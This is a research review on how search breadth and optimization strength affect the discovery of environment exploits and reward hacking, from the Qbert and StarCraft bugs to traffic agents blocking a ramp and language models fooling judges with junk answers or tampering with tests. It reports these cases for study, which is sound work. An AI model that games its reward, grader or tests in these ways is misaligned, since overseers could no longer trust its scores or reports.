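# How Search Breadth and Optimization Strength Affect the Discovery of Environment Exploits

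## Environment exploits, and what breadth and strength of search mean

Programs that learn by trial and error sometimes score well by exploiting a fault in the simulator, game or grading script that trains them. In one case, a team was training software agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Rewards rose during training, which the researchers took for progress until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, took over and fought the battles for them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this story among the 26 it collects.

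The *environment* is the simulator, game, sandbox or task an agent acts in, together with the grader that scores the agent. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the agent's actions or outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by a policy at a task. An *environment exploit* is a way to score well that depends on a bug or missing constraint the environment's designers did not intend. *Reward hacking* is the wider category of getting reward in any unintended way, through a flawed reward or a flawed environment.

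All of these involve a gap between the *proxy reward*, the score that training pushes up, and the *true reward*, the measure of what the designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this gap. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ exist with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. Suppose a robot's owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

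Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. So there is nearly always some change of policy that raises one reward while lowering the other. Whether a given search finds such a change depends on how it picks its attempts.

### A flawed reward or a flawed environment

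Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the agent stays within the rules, but the scoring formula rewards the wrong behavior. In the second, the reward may be sensible, but the environment has a flaw, such as a glitch or an unguarded boundary, that lets the agent skip the challenge.

StarCraft has examples of both kinds of problem. Running out of the controlled area is an environment exploit. In other experiments on the same benchmark, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's races has shields that regrow over time, and the agents learned to put off killing its units so that they could let the shields recover and damage them again. The game was working correctly, so the fault was in the reward. Designers usually fix a problem like this by changing the reward, whereas they fix an environment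 exploit by repairing the environment.

The border between environment exploits and flawed rewards is fuzzy because a reward and an environment jointly define a task, and designers can often fix the same problem by changing either one. The label therefore depends partly on the fix as well as on the behavior. The StarCraft team changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the same behavior under flawed rewards if the team had instead penalized the agents for the handover. When hide-and-seek agents ran away across an endless plain, the designers changed both the reward and the environment.

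Older collections have the same problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) separates "misspecified fitness functions", where fitness is the score that guides an evolutionary search, from "unintended debugging", where evolution reveals a software or hardware bug. A 1997 attempt to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier fits well under unintended debugging. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle stop. But the collection lists a program-repair system under misspecified fitness functions. The system compared each candidate's output with answers stored in files, and one candidate deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect marks to it and its peers. That looks at least as much like a flaw in the environment as in the fitness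 function. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models, would probably classify it as "environment-level exploitation", which covers rewriting tests, tampering with logs and misusing tools.

Exploits of graders are the hardest to classify. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges, and some judges accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer. One can call this flaw a bad reward or a bug in the grading software. Taking advantage of it is an environment exploit if the environment includes its grader.

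The distinction still matters when weighing evidence. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is a much-cited study of how reward hacking grows with an agent's capability. It measured how larger models behaved under nine deliberately flawed rewards. The paper also mentions a real simulator bug in the Atari game Riverraid, where some agents froze their plane at the start of the level and collected reward for staying alive without shooting. It does not report how often this happened at each model size. Its measurements are about flawed rewards and apply to simulator bugs only by analogy.

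### How four kinds of search choose what to try next

A *policy gradient* method trains a single policy. It runs the current policy many times, choosing actions with some randomness so that the rollouts differ, and scores each one. It then adjusts the network to make actions that earned above-average reward more likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted policy. GRPO, the version that Lyu and colleagues used, compares answers within a small group. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer gets a weight of about +2.5 and each of the others about −0.35. An answer that the policy never produces gets no weight, and the method only tries answers that the current policy already has some probability of producing.

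An *evolution strategy* puts the randomness into the network's parameters. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, ran one on up to 1,440 parallel workers. Each step goes as follows:

1. Start from one set of parameters θ and draw n random perturbations ε₁ to εₙ.
2. Run a full rollout with each perturbed policy θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation, and record its score Fᵢ.
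3. Move θ by (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size, so that it shifts toward the perturbations that scored best.

A perturbed policy keeps the same perturbation for the whole rollout, so any quirks it has persist throughout. A policy gradient method adds randomness separately at each action. Salimans and colleagues perturbed policies for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, and reported less reward hacking than with standard reinforcement learning.

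*Novelty search* ignores the score when choosing what to try next. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) has the designer choose a measure of behavior, such as where a robot ends up in a maze. The novelty of a new attempt x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where the neighbors μᵢ come from the current population and an archive of past behaviors that were novel when they were found. The most novel individuals reproduce, with mutations. A two-legged robot is rewarded for falling over in a new way, and once the search has run out of new ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for a moment to do anything new. In a maze whose dead ends lie close to the goal, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average to find a solution, compared with 56,334 when the same algorithm rewarded closeness to the goal.

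*Quality-diversity search* uses the score again, but only to compare similar behaviors. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the standard version. The designer divides possible behaviors or designs into cells, such as one for each combination of robot height and weight. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions, then repeatedly picks a filled cell, mutates the solution stored there, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. The new solution is kept if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there. If the score is speed, a slow, heavy robot is kept as long as no other robot in its cell is faster.

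### Breadth and strength

*Search breadth* is how many different behaviors a search tries, regardless of how much it improves each one. *Optimization strength* is how far a search can push its score, which depends on compute, training steps, model size and available actions. Pan and colleagues define a related term, optimization power, as the "effective search space of policies the agent has access to". This definition partly combines breadth and strength. A large network with fine control over its actions can reach a huge number of policies, but a single training run tries only a small fraction of them.

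Ten million rollouts could be divided among 10,000 unrelated policies, with 1,000 rollouts each and no training. That search is broad but has almost no strength. Training a single policy for all ten million rollouts is a strong search, but it may be very narrow. The broad search should do well on bugs that require unusual behavior but no skill, and the strong search on bugs that require a long, exact sequence of actions, provided that the score rises along the way. The aircraft-braking bug was apparently easy to find, because suspiciously perfect solutions appeared almost at once, although the researcher had expected evolution to need many generations.

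Using a population also does not by itself make a search broad. An evolution strategy tests many policies, but it samples them all around one center, and policies with different parameters may behave the same way. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to take one fixed action whatever was on the screen, and they had to change the network's design to get enough variety. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) saw evolution strategies exploit the environment in some Atari games and get stuck in poor local solutions in others.

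Even novelty search is broad only in terms of the behavior its designer chooses to measure. If the measure records only where a maze robot finishes, a robot that passes through a wall because of a bug counts the same as one that goes around it to the same spot.

### Finding an exploit once, and learning to repeat it

Suppose a single rollout has probability p of hitting a particular bug. The chance that n independent rollouts hit it at least once is

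1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rollout independently has probability p of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of n rollouts finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With many bugs, summing this expression over all of them gives the expected number found. For a p of one in a million, 100,000 rollouts give a chance of about 10%, one million give about 63%, and 10 million give over 99.99%. A large training run can therefore be almost certain to find a bug that testers would be unlikely to find by hand.

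This calculation assumes that rollouts are independent, but rollouts of one policy share its habits, and if those habits rule the bug out, p is zero for all of them. Suppose that one policy in a hundred hits the bug once in 10,000 rollouts and the other ninety-nine never do. Averaged over policies, p is still one in a million. Ten million rollouts of one randomly chosen, untrained policy find the bug with a probability of only about 1%, which is the chance of picking a policy that can hit it. Spread over 10,000 such policies, the same ten million rollouts find it with a probability of over 99.9%. Breadth can therefore matter a great deal even when the number of attempts is fixed. How much depends on how unevenly the ability to trigger a bug is spread among policies, which is an empirical question.

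Training can hit a bug once without learning to exploit it. MAP-Elites can keep a single chance find because one good result is enough to take a cell in its archive. Policy gradients and evolution strategies combine each result with many others. Salimans and colleagues also replaced raw scores with ranks, which stops one extremely high score from dominating an update.

Lyu and colleagues measured the difference using a policy with 1.5 billion parameters that produced 256 answers per training step. They tracked 14 known kinds of junk answer that fool judges. The *propensity* of an exploit is the probability that the policy produces it in one rollout. Its *exposure* is the propensity times the chance that the grader rewards it, often multiplied by the number of rollouts per step. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure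 of about 2.6 rewarded answers per step. *Onset* is the training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold, here a sustained rise of five percentage points in the share of test answers that are wrong, of a junk kind, and accepted.

In the main experiments, every exploit that became widespread had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before onset. In one run where the researchers had done nothing to make junk answers more likely, the policy gave 5 junk answers in 76,800 to a judge known to be easy to fool, and no exploitation followed. By the discovery formula, a policy with that rate was over 99% likely to give at least one junk answer in that many answers. The figure of a few hundred rewards comes from one small model and one training recipe, and in most of the runs the researchers had planted the junk answers through earlier fine-tuning. But the gap between one occurrence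 and several hundred is wide enough that discovery alone cannot explain what a policy learns.

There are three views about what most affects which exploits a search finds. The first is that breadth matters most, because many bugs lie off the path of rising scores, and a search that tries many kinds of behavior, in the spirit of Lehman and Stanley, will find bugs that following the score would miss. The second, which draws on Pan and colleagues, is that strength matters most, because more compute, larger models and finer control allow exploits that a weaker optimizer could not carry out. The third, which Lyu and colleagues test, is that sampling and reward matter most, because a policy first learns the exploit for which it already collects rewards most often.

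## The case that broad search finds bugs gradient methods miss

Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley, Jeff Clune and other researchers in evolutionary computation, which breeds programs through mutation and selection, have long argued that optimizing a score directly is often a poor way to search. They were mainly thinking about how to reach hard goals, but their argument applies fairly directly to bugs that a search can reach only by going through behavior that scores badly.

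### Why chasing a score can fail

A search reaches a *local optimum* when every small change lowers its score, even though much better solutions exist elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* when following the score leads a search to a local optimum. Their example is a woven finger trap, where you have to push your fingers further in to get them out, but doing so would lower a score based on the distance between your hands. They call the intermediate behaviors that a search has to pass through *stepping stones*. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that, in general, the more ambitious the goal, the less information the score gives about which way to go.

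An experiment in the collection by Lehman and colleagues gives this some support. Richard Lenski's team used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete, to see whether evolution could produce a program that tests if two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations did. In several of them, the successful program descended from ancestors with harmful mutations, and in two cases a mutation halved fitness before a later one completed the function. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded those ancestors. Avida did not reward novelty, so the result is evidence that a population can sometimes get past a drop in fitness simply because its weaker members survive for a while.

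Stanley got the idea for novelty search from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. He was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car. He was not looking for one, and someone scoring pictures by their likeness to a car would probably not have started from an alien face.

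### Novelty search in experiments

Lehman and Stanley started novelty search from a population of small random neural networks. Mutations sometimes added neurons and connections, so simple behaviors tended to appear before more complex ones. A behavior entered the archive only if its novelty was above a set threshold. The algorithm used the goal only to check whether any network had reached it. It described a maze robot's behavior by where the robot ended up, and a two-legged robot's behavior by the position of its center of mass at each second of a 15-second trial.

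In one maze, a robot has to move through areas far from the goal before it can reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 attempts on average. When the same algorithm rewarded closeness to the goal, it solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, about as often as when it chose parents at random (4 of 40).

The difference was smaller on the walking task. Robots from novelty search walked 4.0 meters on average, compared with 2.9 meters for robots selected for distance. The best robots walked 13.7 and 6.8 meters, respectively. Over 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward and falling scores better than a clumsy first attempt at walking.

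Both sides of these comparisons used a population, identical settings, and a mechanism that protects unusual network structures from competition. Even with a population of varied networks, the score-driven search failed in 37 of 40 runs on the hard maze. The improvement came from rewarding new behavior. This is good evidence for using novelty to guide search, but it does not show that populations beat single policies, and Lehman and Stanley did not test a policy gradient method.

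Novelty search also works with a fairly wide range of behavior descriptions. It still solved the hard maze when the description recorded the robot's position 200 times during a trial and, more slowly, when the description distinguished only 16 regions. But it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when the description was just the robot's distance from the goal, which lumps together places on opposite sides of the maze. The result with the detailed description is encouraging for finding bugs, because a record of the whole path would show a robot slipping through a wall, and the experiment suggests that this much detail need not make the search fail.

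Openings in the environment are a bigger problem for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could leave it for endless empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for the score-driven search. Every new spot outside the maze counted as novel, so robots could keep being rewarded for novelty without learning anything about the maze. Similarly, novelty search might easily find a bug that lets an agent leave the map, then spend the rest of its budget outside and miss any other bugs.

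An agent can also exploit the novelty measure itself. Dharna and colleagues describe how the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for seeing screens unlike those it had seen before. The agent left the first room quickly and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly different screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed the problem.

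Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better". It doesn't tend to improve a solution after finding it, so they suggest using an ordinary score-driven search to refine promising solutions. Finding an exploit that takes skill to carry out would probably require both kinds of search.

### The Qbert bug

In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and has to change the color of each one to finish the level. In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues used two evolution strategies to train agents on Qbert and seven other Atari games. One was their reimplementation of a strategy that Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had published the year before, and the other was a "canonical" strategy from the 1970s.

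In each iteration, both strategies test 798 randomly perturbed copies of one network with 1.7 million parameters and rank them by game score. OpenAI's strategy uses all 798 ranks to estimate the direction in which scores rise. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm, although it adds randomness to the parameters and not to each action. The canonical strategy keeps only the best 50 copies and moves to their weighted average. The paper's formula gives the best copy about 8% of the total weight, compared with about 0.25% of the total rank weight in OpenAI's strategy.

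Each strategy had three training runs per game, and each run used 400 processors for ten hours. The researchers then played 30 games with each final network, starting each game with up to 30 idle moves so that the games would differ. They did the same with the networks from an early checkpoint, about two hours into training. The average Qbert scores were:

| Run, ordered by score | OpenAI's strategy, early | Canonical strategy, early | OpenAI's strategy, final | Canonical strategy, final |
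|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,275 | 8,000 | 12,775 | 263,242 |
| Middle | 1,400 | 6,625 | 5,075 | 16,673 |
| Worst | 1,250 | 5,850 | 4,300 | 5,137 |

The canonical strategy found two odd ways to play. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick.

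In the other, the agent finishes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game does not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the best previous score was around 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

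The two papers disagree about the baiting trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a life lost and then earned back, which would make the trick a clever use of the game's normal rules. Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and that this was a known bug. Chrabaszcz and Hutter also co-wrote the Lehman collection, so its version may be a correction. Only the blinking platforms are clearly a bug in both accounts.

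The average score of 263,242 is misleading because the agent could not trigger the bug reliably. The same network scored low in 22 of the 30 test games. The 30 games total about 7.9 million points. If the 22 low-scoring games averaged around 5,000 points each, they contributed only 110,000, and the other eight must have averaged about 973,000. That split would give a standard deviation of roughly 430,000, which fits the reported 433,050. So the network exploited the bug in about 27% of games, and probably no game scored near the average.

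### What the population can explain

The experiment gives little support for the idea that an evolution strategy found a bug gradient methods had missed for years because it tried so many policies at once. OpenAI's evolution strategy also tried 798 policies per iteration, but none of its three runs reached comparable scores, so population size cannot explain the difference between the two strategies.

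The difference between the two strategies may be due to chance. Only one of the canonical strategy's three runs reached the huge score. If both strategies were equally good at finding the bug and one of the six runs was going to find it, there was a 50% chance that it would be a canonical run. Across all eight games, the canonical strategy did significantly better in 9 of 24 paired comparisons and significantly worse in 7, so it was not a stronger optimizer in general.

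If the difference is real, I would look first at how the strategies use their results. The canonical strategy follows its few best copies much more closely, so a rare lucky game could pull its network toward the bug. OpenAI's strategy would mostly average that game out with the others. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Qbert bug. If it is right, finding the bug depends on how strongly a search responds to a rare success rather than on how many behaviors it tries.

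Training time could also explain the enormous score. At the early checkpoint, none of the six networks averaged above 8,275. The enormous score appeared only in the final networks, after about five times as much training, as one would expect if optimization strength were the cause.

A comparison with ordinary policy gradient methods is harder still, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not run one under matched conditions. They compared the agents' styles of play by watching them. Two details of their setup could have favored the strange strategies whatever the optimizer:

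- **They did not clip rewards.** Researchers who train reinforcement learning agents on Atari games often cut every reward down to a small range, such as −1 to 1, to keep training stable. A reward of 500 points then counts the same as a reward of 25, and an agent has less reason to give up on the level to chase a few large payoffs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues themselves link the lack of clipping to their agents' focus on big rewards in Space Invaders and Alien.
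- **They let a training game continue after the agent lost a life,** so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. If the game had ended at the first death, baiting the enemy off the pyramid would have paid only once.

Clipping would clearly weaken the baiting trick, but its effect on the blinking-platform bug is less certain. A million points over at most 25,000 decisions is about 40 points per decision. If they came as many small rewards, the bug would still have been very attractive to an agent trained with clipping, but if they came as a few huge rewards, clipping would have removed almost all of their value. A fair test would train a policy gradient agent without clipping, with the same rule about lost lives and the same number of games.

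The variation between runs of the same strategy better supports breadth. Three runs of the canonical strategy on Qbert differed only in their random choices, yet their final average scores ranged from about 5,000 to over 263,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest managing a population of whole training runs for this reason. Separate runs can reach quite different solutions, whereas the 798 copies of one network within a run may all miss the same ones. In Seaquest, another game, however, most runs of both strategies converged on the same poor solution, in which the agent dives to the bottom of the sea, shoots left and right, and soon dies from lack of oxygen.

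A population can also make an exploit less likely to persist. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of nonsense symbols, but an evolution strategy with 30 perturbed copies did not. They explain that an evolution strategy improves the average reward of many nearby models, and an exploit that works for one model but fails for its neighbors lowers that average. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the flaw was in the reward, not the environment. But it implies that an evolution strategy would favor bugs that many similar policies can trigger and would tend to miss bugs that require exact parameter values.

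### Bugs in physics simulators, and in a learned copy of Doom

The collection by Lehman and colleagues contains many more bugs that evolution found, which seem to show what populations can do. Three of them were found in very different ways.

A search needed hardly any intermediate steps to reach the aircraft-braking bug, in which a huge force overflowed to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot, and zero force meant no stress. If an extreme force was enough to trigger the bug, random sampling would probably have found it too.

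In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and some of them exploited a bug in his simulator. It calculated motion in discrete steps, using a simple method whose errors grew when parts moved fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. If faster twitching produced more speed, evolution could have reached this bug gradually, because each small increase in twitching would have raised a creature's score.

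Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the robots to a few cells. With the larger steps, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the force that corrected the error threw them upward. The robots vibrated across the floor as a result. Breadth mattered here in the sense that evolution could change the robot's body. An agent learning to control a fixed body could not have reduced its number of cells, whichever optimizer trained it.

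These three cases are weak evidence for the stepping-stone argument, because evolution was following a score in each one and none obviously required worse behavior first. A policy gradient method with the same choices available might well have found the braking and swimming bugs. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have also exploited physics simulators, as when hide-and-seek players surfed on boxes. The collection can't be used to compare how often each method finds such bugs. Its editors asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists and picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so there is no comparison group and no count of the experiments in which evolution found nothing odd.

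Sometimes a very small evolved controller is enough to find an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced the video game Doom with a learned imitation of it. One neural network compressed each frame of the game into a short code, and another predicted the next code from the current one and the player's action. They trained a tiny controller entirely inside this imitation using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its random perturbations. The controller was supposed to learn to avoid the monsters' fireballs. In some rollouts, it instead moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting, and when a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball disappear.

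The trick worked only in the imitation. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an agent trained this way can seek out situations far from anything in the predictor's training data, where the predictions are wrong. Their controller also had access to the predictor's internal state, which they compare to seeing the game engine's memory. This case is evidence against the idea that only large, powerful models can exploit an environment. But it is weak evidence for comparing evolution with gradient methods, because Ha and Schmidhuber did not report a gradient-trained controller with the same access, and that access may have mattered more than the training method.

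### Two robots that moved without using their feet

Quality-diversity search provides the better examples of breadth. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they used MAP-Elites to build a large collection of gaits in simulation. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait for every combination. In one combination the feet never touched the ground, which the team assumed was impossible. Lehman and colleagues recount that the algorithm found a gait for it, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

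The second robot was a simulated humanoid. Such simulations usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Dharna and colleagues report that when Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground close to 0% of the time.

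The humanoid's algorithm combined reinforcement learning with evolution, so this pair is poor evidence for the conclusion Dharna and colleagues draw from the resemblance, that the two methods routinely find similar exploits. That conclusion may still be true in general. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) describe the algorithm in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*. A policy gradient method estimates three directions in which to change the network: one makes the robot faster, and the other two increase the ground contact of the left and right foot. The algorithm combines these directions in many random proportions to produce a batch of new policies. It tests them and stores the good ones in an archive, which has a cell for each combination of left and right foot contact. An evolution strategy then shifts the proportions toward those that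 improved the archive most, which tends to move the search into cells that are still empty.

Both searches used an archive with a place for a robot that does not use its feet. The designers included that place even though they did not expect anything to fill it. A slow, awkward gait could stay there, whereas a search that rewarded only speed might have found the same gait and discarded it as soon as it found a faster one.

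Neither gait depends on faulty physics. Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow walk as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, and the humanoid used its hips only after the researchers removed a restriction. A robot arm in the same collection comes closer to an environment exploit. Researchers were using MAP-Elites to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible, and for one experiment they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. The algorithm found that the arm could push the box toward its base, then sweep the gripper across the table so fast that the box forced the gripper's fingers open and lodged between them. The arm could then carry the box to places it could not have reached by pushing.

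That sequence looks like an exploit that breadth should help find. Its early moves are of little use until the box is in the gripper, and a search that keeps a way of reaching every spot on the table can try it from many starting points. But the evidence is a single anecdote without a comparison. The humanoid story also lacks a comparison, since it includes no run in which an ordinary policy gradient method trained the robot for speed with the height rule removed. It is therefore unclear whether such a method would have missed the hip movement or found it and then abandoned it.

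## The case that stronger optimization uncovers more exploits

Ordinary policy gradient methods have also produced agents that exploit bugs in their simulators, often after very long training. This suggests a simpler explanation for many of the bugs that evolutionary search found. Perhaps any search that optimizes a score strongly enough will find the faults in its environment, and the amount of optimization matters more than the type.

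A formal argument also supports this case. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank two available policies in opposite orders. Adding policies can therefore make a proxy hackable, but it can never make a hackable proxy unhackable, because the original two policies are still available. The argument doesn't address which of the available policies a search will try.

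### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues tested the idea by training agents on deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulators, then scoring them on the true rewards. They treat an agent's optimization power as depending on the size of its model, how long it trains, and how finely it can act and observe.

In the traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social restrictions in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the policy flies a plane over a river.

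The main experiment varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. The results for the nine pairs of proxy and true reward were:

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
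| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| COVID | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

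Larger models did worse on the true reward in five of the nine pairs. In four of these, the drop came suddenly at a threshold size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. Three of the four sudden drops were in the traffic simulator, so the evidence for them is less varied than it may appear.

The four pairs without a drop show that a flawed proxy does not have to cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is right, so picking the highest-scoring output is harmless. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor behavior that optimization can reach.

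Pan and colleagues also ran three smaller experiments, each of which varied a different kind of strength:

- In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. At first both rewards rose, but then the proxy kept rising at the expense of the true reward.
- In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps gave the agent finer control. The proxy reward stayed about the same, and the true reward fell.
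- In the COVID simulator, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

Only the Riverraid experiment clearly shows an agent raising its proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In the other two experiments, the extra control or information did not raise the proxy reward. This may be because many policies earn about the same proxy reward, and more options let training settle on one with a worse true reward.

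In Riverraid, apparently the same flawed reward did harm as training got longer but not as models grew. A finding about one kind of optimization strength, such as model size, may therefore not carry over to another, such as training time.

### Cars that refuse to merge

The clearest of the sudden drops came in a task where cars merge from a ramp onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) used a version of this task in which the proxy gives a weight of 1 to speed, 1 to acceleration and 0.1 to the gap between cars. The true reward is the same except that commute time replaces speed.

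Pan and colleagues found that smaller policies merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp. To see why stopping earns a higher reward, suppose that 20 highway cars travel at 10 meters per second if one car merges at the same speed, and at 12 if it stops on the ramp. The average speed is 10 if the car merges and (20 × 12 + 0) / 21, or about 11.4, if it stops, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

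*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured how much damage this does. When the automated cars drove like humans, the true reward was −2,280. Policies trained on average speed had a median true reward of −57,380 over five runs, about 25 times worse. Policies trained directly on the true reward reached −930, so reinforcement learning could find good policies when it was given the right reward. These results show how much damage the exploit does, but not how the damage grows with optimization strength.

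Other optimizers also raise average speed on merging tasks. Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues compared two policy gradient methods with an evolution strategy and another random search over parameters in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*. When a quarter of the cars were automated, the four methods reached average speeds between 11.1 and 17.3 meters per second, compared with 7.4 for human driving. This fits the view that any decent optimizer will raise a score, although the evolution strategy's lead suggests that the type of optimizer also matters somewhat. Average speed can rise through either smooth merging or blocked ramps, so these speeds alone do not show that any method found the exploit.

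It is not obvious why the exploit needed a larger model. For this pair, Pan and colleagues' example of a trustworthy policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units. Stopping a car seems easier than timing a merge, so a small network could probably represent the exploit. If so, the larger models were better at finding the exploit during training rather than at carrying it out. One could test this by training a small network to copy a larger one and checking whether it also blocks the ramp.

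### Why a sudden drop defeats extrapolation

Developers often predict how a large model will behave by measuring smaller ones and extending the trend. This works when the larger model does the same thing a little better or worse. For learned reward models, the gap between proxy and true reward follows fairly predictable curves, as Wang and colleagues describe. But extending the trend can fail when the larger model changes strategy.

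Suppose a policy of size s can earn a proxy reward of M(s) by merging or B(s) by blocking the ramp, and training finds whichever is higher. Merging earns more up to some size s*, and blocking earns more beyond it. The proxy reward is the larger of M(s) and B(s), so it does not jump when the policy switches, but the true reward falls abruptly from the value of merging to the value of blocking. Every measurement below s* comes from a policy that merges, so a curve fitted to those points gives no information about how bad blocking will be, however well it fits.

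In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward also rose rapidly at the threshold, which the simple model above does not predict. The jump suggests that a higher score was already available, but smaller policies missed it because they could not carry out the better strategy or because training had not found it. In that case, a designer could get some warning without training a large model, by programming a car to stop on the ramp and checking its score.

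Measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward would give little warning of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 rollouts for each policy they checked, and agents hacked their rewards in several pairs where the correlation was strongly positive. The merging pair had a negative correlation, but Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one in their version when the cars drove like humans. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from normal driving provide almost no evidence about what happens when a car does.

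Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. On the merging pair, two detectors that averaged the differences over a rollout scored 53% and 55%, and a third that used the range of the differences scored 71%. These percentages are rough because the pair had 23 clearly labeled policies, of which 7 were bad.

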